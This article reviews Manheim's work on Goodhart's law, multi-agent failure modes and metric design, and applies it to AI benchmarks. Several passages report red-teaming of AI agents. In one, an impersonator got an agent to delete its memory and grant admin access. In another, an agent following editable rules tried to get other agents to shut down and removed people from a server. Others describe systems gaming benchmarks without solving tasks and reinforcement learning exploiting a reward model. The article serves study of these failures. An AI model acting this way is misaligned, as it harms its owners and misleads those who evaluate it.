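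High-frequency trading provides examples of two of these modes. In "momentum ignition", a trader tries to start a price movement that lures other traders, or their algorithms, into buying or selling. Manheim counts this as adversarial optimization if the trader uses genuine trades, and as spoofing, which is illegal, if the trader posts orders and quickly cancels them. He describes the spoofing as alleged and gives no figures for either practice. The discussion under his draft of the five modes, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, also covers the difficulty of getting details of trading strategies from the people who design them.

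### Whether these failures are unavoidable

Manheim argues that such failures are in some sense inevitable, and uses poker to show why. He counts about 2.8 trillion possible deals in two-player Texas Hold'em without betting, and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ with four players. (His formula divides by 2P for P players instead of 2 to the power P, which doubles the four-player figure but doesn't affect the argument.) When two players can bet, even with at most three rounds of betting at each stage, the game has a complexity of around 10¹⁸. Betting between two people therefore adds about as much complexity as two more players would.

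In poker, each bet reveals something about a player's hidden cards, so opponents must update their beliefs. The bet may be meant to mislead them, so they must also model the player's strategy. A strong player plans for how others will react to each option. Manheim considers most real systems much broader than poker, so no agent in them could fully represent all of this.

He combines this with a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Manheim argues conversely that if a system is more complex than an agent's model of it, the agent's control will be imperfect. The system includes other agents that are modelling the agent in turn, so the agent's model is always incomplete.

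This supports the claim that control is imperfect, but Manheim also needs to show that agents harm their own results, which his definition of failure requires. A thermostat with no model of the building can keep a room comfortable. The poker programs he cites had already beaten top professionals at two-player no-limit Hold'em without fully solving the game. In the steering example, three agents who each push by 3 reach a total of 9 and do no harm, although they know no more about each other than the three who each pushed by 4.

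The argument implies that an agent with an incomplete model can't be sure it is on the safe side of every threshold, and this becomes more worrying as agents gain more power to change the system. Manheim is inconsistent about how far to take this point. He calls it "unquestionable" that the failures will continue, then says in his conclusion that they are "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated."

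### Failures among AI agents

Manheim wrote in 2019 that the failures seen by then were "minimally disruptive", partly because deployed agents were still rudimentary. Researchers have since tested much more capable agents.

Hammond and colleagues produced a coordination failure between language models that controlled simulated cars. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian conventions. The models failed in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards, although both still had the objective of clearing a path. The result shows that mismatched conventions can cause frequent failures, but because the researchers created the mismatch on purpose, it doesn't show how often independently built systems will have one.

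They also describe a 2024 test in which groups of AI agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Of the 15 language models tested, the best kept the resource from collapsing 54% of the time. The test resembles Manheim's fishing example, except that his fleets can't see the total stock. The models are now old, so the figure isn't a good guide to how current models would perform.

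Manheim later took part in a less controlled study. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents persistent memory, email, chat channels and the ability to run programs on their own machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

One researcher tried four ways to trap agents in an endless loop. The first attempt ended properly when the agent found nothing left to check. In the last, the researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), and the agents started designing a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for. Shapira and colleagues link this to Manheim's prediction of accidental steering. The link is weak because an outsider had told both agents to keep replying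 and neither was overoptimizing a metric.

The evidence for spoofing is clearer. A researcher changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the two had already talked, the agent noticed the change because the researcher's account ID was still the same. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files when asked and handed over administrative access.

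Another researcher achieved something close to goal co-option by persuading an agent to follow a list of rules in a document that the researcher could edit. After the researcher added new rules, the agent tried to get other agents to shut down and removed people from a chat server. It also shared the document with a second agent, unprompted. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, recently or coercively. An opponent can exploit this weakness in recognizing authority without knowing any metric.

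Interaction also helped in some cases. One agent refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another complied. When they compared notes, the first warned the second that the requests looked like social engineering, and they agreed to be more careful. In another case, two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they then checked the claim by sending a question to the account that might have been stolen, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation.

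These cases show that the failures can happen with capable agents and real tools. We can't use them to estimate how often the failures happen, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't record every attempt that failed.

### Whether the list is complete

Manheim calls his list "conceptually complete", but notes that it mostly covers two-party cases and omits both other factors that can worsen metric failures and failures unrelated to overoptimization, such as those caused by biased training data. He was more tentative in his draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, where he intended the five modes to be exhaustive and not to overlap but wasn't sure of either. He had looked for failures that require three or more parties and couldn't find any.

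The doubt about overlap was justified, since the draft puts the Campbell's law model under goal co-option and the published paper puts it under adversarial optimization. Whether the list is complete depends on what it is supposed to cover. Hammond and colleagues call Manheim's paper the report most similar to their own, but they think overoptimization can't neatly capture every source of multi-agent risk. They instead sort failures by the agents' incentives into miscoordination among agents with the same objective, conflict among agents with different objectives, and collusion among agents that people wanted to compete. Collusion is the clearest gap in Manheim's list, which leaves it out because he counts only harm to the agents themselves.

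Manheim later said that he had cleared up less of the confusion than he had hoped. He also described all multi-agent failures as single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This description fits most of his models. The steering example is an extremal failure that no agent could reach alone, and the noisy scores example is a regressional one.

Yet Shapira and colleagues, including Manheim, write that communication between agents creates situations with "no single-agent analog". Their example is an agent that read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code to compare. The two positions are compatible if the earlier one is only about how metrics and goals diverge, since this agent wasn't optimizing a metric. The example also may not need a second agent, since a lone agent could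 misread its own log in the same way.

### What Manheim thought would help

Manheim reviewed existing safety methods and expected that combining them could reduce these failures but not eliminate them. Several limit how hard an agent optimizes. A quantilizer, for example, picks at random among the top-rated actions, which makes it less likely to push a system to an extreme or to exploit another agent. But Manheim thought being a quantilizer would not protect an agent from exploitation or prevent failures that come from interaction.

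A quantilizer doesn't stop an exploiter. Suppose a purchasing program scores 100 offers and picks at random from the top 10. A seller who can fake the ten highest scores will win every time. The seller would need to fake only one score to beat a program that always took the best offer, so the quantilizer makes the attack more work but doesn't prevent it. Restraint by each agent doesn't solve the steering problem either. If the agents in the earlier example cut their pushes from 4 to 3, three of them bring the metric to 9, below the threshold of 10, but a fourth brings it to 12. How much restraint is enough depends on how many others are acting, which the agents may not know.

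Isolating an AI system from the world would prevent all five failure modes, if the barrier held. Formal safety guarantees are more practical where people understand the domain well. Manheim cites a model for self-driving cars that relies on the physics of avoiding collisions. Such a model might not help with driving conventions, however. The cars in the emergency-vehicle test could have avoided hitting each other and still blocked the road.

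Manheim expected less from human oversight, because many systems already act too fast for it and people are easy to exploit. Giving each agent the right goals is the main long-term approach to safety, but he worried that the complexity of human values would leave openings for exploitation. Hammond and colleagues add that agents perfectly aligned with different people can still conflict when those people's interests differ.

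Manheim also suggested redesigning the systems in which agents meet, such as financial markets, and building agents that fail gracefully when exploited. He wanted this done before wide deployment because he doubted that safer designs introduced later could stop failures among agents already in use, unless those agents were recalled. As a simpler repair, Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent user ID in an agent's instructions. This would partly close the gap that the display-name trick exploited, but only on platforms that provide such an ID.

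## Manheim's advice on designing metrics, and the cases behind it

Manheim's advice on metrics starts from his 2016 essay for Ribbonfarm, which gives three reasons why people measure things: their intuition is often wrong, they can't always trust each other, and many systems are too complex to grasp directly. For example, a low staff turnover rate can correct an executive's poor opinion of a manager, and a clinical trial means a drug regulator doesn't have to take a company's word. Manheim thought metrics had improved the world overall.

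He also thought that every metric reduces many dimensions to one number and leaves out what causes what. People then treat the number as the thing it measures, as when they read a rise in IQ scores as a rise in intelligence. He ends the essay by warning that nobody can be careful enough with metrics.

The papers that followed are more hopeful. In his 2018 working paper, Manheim advised designers to choose metrics closer to the true goal and to keep people from exploiting the remaining gap between the two. He added a step-by-step design process in January 2020, and the 2023 article in the journal *Patterns* extended the discussion to academic metrics.

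### Four causes of failure

In the 2023 article, Manheim groups failures by what went wrong in the design and leaves the mathematical mechanisms to the taxonomy. One cause is unsuitable data. For example, nutrition researchers often ask people what they ate because asking is easy, although the answers are inaccurate and simple to falsify.

Another is imperfect correlation, which includes metrics connected to the goal only through something else. A team might use sprint speed to judge athleticism, and athleticism to predict success in its sport. If each of those two links has a correlation of 0.6, the correlation between speed and success could be anything from −0.28 to 1. (Manheim writes that correlation is "not commutative", but he means that it isn't transitive.)

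Designers can also misuse a correlation by rewarding something that merely accompanies the goal. Suppose a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for each question. Pupils will ask more questions, including some that waste the class's time.

The last cause is a goal that is unclear or conflicts with itself. Schools are supposed to prepare pupils for jobs, make them curious, help them lead satisfying lives and turn them into informed citizens. These aims are hard to measure and sometimes compete, and the people who set priorities seldom discuss them.

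This cause adds something the 2018 taxonomy can't describe, because the taxonomy gives every state a single goal value G(s), and a group may have no such value. Suppose one member of a school board ranks science first, then art, then sport. A second ranks art first, then sport, then science, and a third ranks sport first, then science, then art. By two votes to one, the board prefers science to art, art to sport, and sport to science. No set of numbers can match those preferences, so there is no G for a metric to represent. The 2016 essay refers to Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns this kind of difficulty. A metric can fail in this way before anyone optimizes it, so the failure isn't a Goodhart effect under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition.

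Manheim's remedy is a structured discussion that aims for a compromise everyone can accept, even if nobody thinks it is the best option. He thinks a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than no metric. But these discussions take a lot of time and analysis, so they don't suit small decisions.

### The strategies and what they cost

Manheim wants a metric to be available, cheap, quick, simple, fair, trusted and hard to corrupt. In a table in the article, he rates each strategy with pluses and minuses on all of these except trust. The ratings are his own judgements, not measurements.

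Once designers have a metric in mind, he recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could raise the number without helping the goal. It resembles the pre-mortem, an exercise popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, in which a team supposes that its project has failed and asks why. Designers can then change the metric or attach conditions to the reward. They can go too far, though, by closing every loophole with a rule. If a school counts classroom hours, teachers may neglect lesson planning. If the school then requires fixed amounts of planning, teachers lose the freedom to decide what their pupils need.

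Manheim also recommends monitoring behaviour after the metric is in use, since nobody will foresee everything. A company that rewards sales can watch for falling repeat business, an early sign that its staff are selling too aggressively. He rates monitoring as good for fairness and resistance to corruption, but bad for availability, cost and speed.

**Diversification** means using several measures. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's rating, then science, art and sport count for nothing. Even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, gives the school a reason not to drop art. But with more measures, people find it harder to see what to focus on, and designers must work out how to protect each new measure from gaming. Adding measures also doesn't help when people can game them all in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects, for example, does nothing to prevent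 cheating on tests, and it uses up more lesson time.

Combining the measures into one score can also reverse a ranking. Suppose district A's pupils average 80 if they come from rich families and 60 if they come from poor ones, while district B's average 78 and 58. If a fifth of A's pupils and four-fifths of B's are rich, the overall averages are 64 for A and 74 for B. The combined score puts B well ahead, although A does better with both groups. Manheim cites an analysis of American school rankings that found such reversals.

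Keeping a metric secret stops people from targeting it, but they can still work toward the goal if they understand it, as pupils do when they study for an exam without seeing the questions. Pupils who don't know the subject of the exam can only guess what to study. Secrecy can also seem unfair, and people gradually work out the metric by seeing who gets rewarded. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work best when designers use them once and then replace them.

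A designer can instead choose the metric after the work is done, and ignore or punish any gaming they find. This can keep the metric simple, but it delays feedback and lets evaluators justify a decision they have already made. To limit that risk, Manheim suggests announcing a set of measures in advance and later only changing their weights or dropping some. An uninvolved third party could make the choice.

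**Randomization** means choosing the metric by chance instead of leaving the choice to the evaluator. Suppose an employee can either game measure A or work honestly. Gaming earns 10 if the employer uses A and nothing if the employer uses measure B, while honest work earns 6 on either. If the employer is certain to use A, gaming earns more. If the employer tosses a coin between A and B after the work is done, gaming earns 5 on average and honest work still earns 6. Honest work earns more as long as the chance of A is below 60%.

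This works only for an employee who cares about the average score. If promotion requires a score of at least 8, an employee who games the metric has a 50% chance of promotion, while an honest one has none. It also fails if the trick that works on A works on B, because gaming then scores 10 however the coin lands. Manheim rates randomization as bad for simplicity and fairness, since two people who did equally good work can get different rewards.

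Human judgement can cover what numbers miss. Programmers who rate each other's work, for example, won't reward fast but sloppy code. But the ratings take up working time, and they encourage flattery, or backstabbing if one person's gain is another's loss.

Designers can also limit how much people gain by pushing a metric. A salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a target has less reason to steal credit from colleagues than one who is paid for every sale. But the bonus doesn't reward progress beyond the target, and people may still cheat to reach it.

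When the harm from a metric outweighs the benefit, Manheim recommends dropping it. An organization can still keep the measurements and use them only for feedback, perhaps to find strong employees who could mentor weaker ones. He also sees drawbacks to abandoning measurement, shown as minuses in the table, probably because somebody's discretion has to replace the metric.

He supports this option with studies of civil servants by Imran Rasul and colleagues. One study, in Nigeria, found that government organizations completed their public projects more fully where officials had more autonomy, and less fully where managers relied more on incentives and monitoring. The study was observational, so poor results may have led some managers to monitor more closely. It also examined management in general and didn't compare a particular metric with having none.

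The article combines these ideas into a six-step process:

1. Understand the system, including its causes and the people the metric will affect.
2. Identify the immediate and longer-term goals.
3. Decide which qualities matter most, such as speed or fairness.
4. List possible measures, and note what each one leaves out.
5. Plan how to use the measures, and run a pre-mortem.
6. Set a date for reviewing the metric, and decide what would trigger an earlier review.

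Manheim thinks many organizations take whatever metric looks feasible at first glance, in effect starting at step four. He suggests spending effort in proportion to the stakes, and accepts that an easy metric is sometimes good enough.

### What the cases show

Manheim's main example of a poorly designed metric is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A scientist has an index of h if h of their papers have at least h citations each. Ten papers with 10 citations each give an index of 10, while a single paper with 5,000 citations gives an index of 1. Hirsch recommended the index partly because anyone could easily compute it from a citation database. Universities and funders now use it in decisions about tenure and grants, although "scientific output" was never a clear goal. Manheim argues that academic metrics like this undervalue datasets and software, which get fewer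 citations than their importance deserves. The index fits its goal poorly, but he offers no data on whether it changed how scientists work.

The phonics check, a reading test for English pupils in Year 1, began as a way to identify children at risk of reading problems. Researchers found it valid for that purpose, but the government then used it to judge schools and teachers. The measure had become a metric, which suggests that an organization can't rely on a promise to use measurements only for feedback. The article doesn't report whether the check became worse at identifying struggling readers.

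The evidence is weaker for flight-duty limits. Regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work and required airlines to log them. According to Steven Shorrock, whom Manheim quotes, airlines then treated the limit as a target. Manheim says only that crews are possibly more overworked than before. That claim would be hard to check because it makes a comparison with a time before anyone logged the hours.

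Under the emissions credits scheme, countries that beat their targets could transfer credits to others that missed theirs. A published investigation found that a glut made these credits worthless. Manheim blames the lack of any further incentive once a country had met its target, and suggests that a tax on emissions might have worked better. However, an oversupply of credits could have ruined the scheme even with stricter targets, so the case doesn't show that the lack of incentive caused the failure.

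Thomas and Uminsky report a case with better data in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020). England set a target for waiting times in emergency departments during the 2000s. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were. Some hospitals had kept patients waiting in ambulances or put stretchers in hallways and classified them as beds. The patient survey, which revealed the discrepancy, is an example of the monitoring that Manheim recommends.

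Cases like these can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but not how common it is, because writers on metrics choose cases that went wrong. They also provide little evidence about whether Manheim's strategies work. The flight-duty and emissions cases are examples of limits causing trouble, and the phonics case is a warning about feedback-only measurement. Manheim doesn't test any of the strategies, although he mentions that an organization could do so by randomly assigning different metrics to different groups and comparing the results.

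### How far the advice carries over to AI

Manheim barely discusses AI in the article, noting only that poorly designed metrics in machine-learning algorithms "will be exploited" too. But in the 2020 version, he writes that his work on AI systems with several agents prompted much of his thinking about human institutions. Several of his strategies have rough counterparts in later research on AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, though he didn't draw these parallels himself.

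Language-model benchmarks often have unclear goals. *Measuring what matters*, an Oxford Internet Institute review, found that about half of the benchmarks it examined tested something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without a clear and uncontested definition of it. Keeping such a test secret or adding random questions wouldn't fix that.

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed work on secrecy and randomization. In its model, an evaluator wants AI systems that do well on every task that matters to society, but knows only some of those tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, developers have no reason to work on anything else, even if the exact questions never leak. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random after the developer has built its model, the developer does best by training for everything it thinks might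 come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss under this scheme is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and society's priorities. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task, and the distance runs from 0 to 1. If ten tasks matter equally and the developer expects the test to come from only nine of them, with equal chances, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most 0.4B. If four tasks matter equally and the developer expects only three, the distance is 0.25 and the limit is B, which guarantees nothing because the loss can never exceed B anyway. The scheme therefore relies on developers who already have a good idea of what matters.

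A score based on one random task is also very noisy. Using more tasks reduces the noise, but if the evaluator reveals them after each round, developers gradually learn what it tends to test. Manheim expected secret metrics to decay in the same way. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep finding and adding neglected kinds of task, because new questions of the old kinds aren't enough.

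Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter that applies Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart's law to AI benchmarks, adds that a fixed test can work as long as it stays secret. Developers can still learn about the test by submitting many models and comparing the scores. One defence, the Ladder algorithm, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. The drawback is that developers get less feedback.

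The chapter also proposes that the evaluator publish a precise description of the ability being tested and some practice benchmarks, but keep the real test private. A model that does much worse on the private test than its practice scores predict has probably been tuned to the practice material. This would meet Manheim's condition that people understand the goal, although the chapter describes the design as an aspiration.

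To diversify metrics, Thomas and Uminsky recommend using a range of them alongside qualitative accounts, without combining them into a single score. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes "measurement trees", in which each number summarizes the ones beneath it. A reader can see the overall result and trace it back to its parts, which would expose a reversal like the one between the two school districts.

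Manheim's warning about shared weaknesses also applies here. *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, a Berkeley post that Anon84 shared on the forum Hacker News in April 2026, describes near-perfect scores on several leading benchmarks, achieved without solving a single task. The methods varied, but every benchmark was vulnerable to a system that pursued the score instead of the task, so averaging the scores would have produced another near-perfect score.

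Human judgement has its own problems. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter mentions concerns that developers submit versions tuned to the questions its users tend to ask. Developers also decide which benchmark results to highlight. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that these choices serve market positioning more than scientific evaluation. Manheim wanted an uninvolved party to make any choice of metric after the fact, but developers have a stake in their own models' results.

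The advice on secrecy applies less well to the rewards used in training. A company can keep a test secret from its competitors, but it can't hide a reward from a model trained on it, because every score gives the model information about how to get a high one. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning exploited the reward model's errors using only its scores. Limiting maximization looks more promising, since the gold score rose before it fell and stopping near the peak would have kept the gains. But a developer needs a measure other than the reward to know where that peak is.
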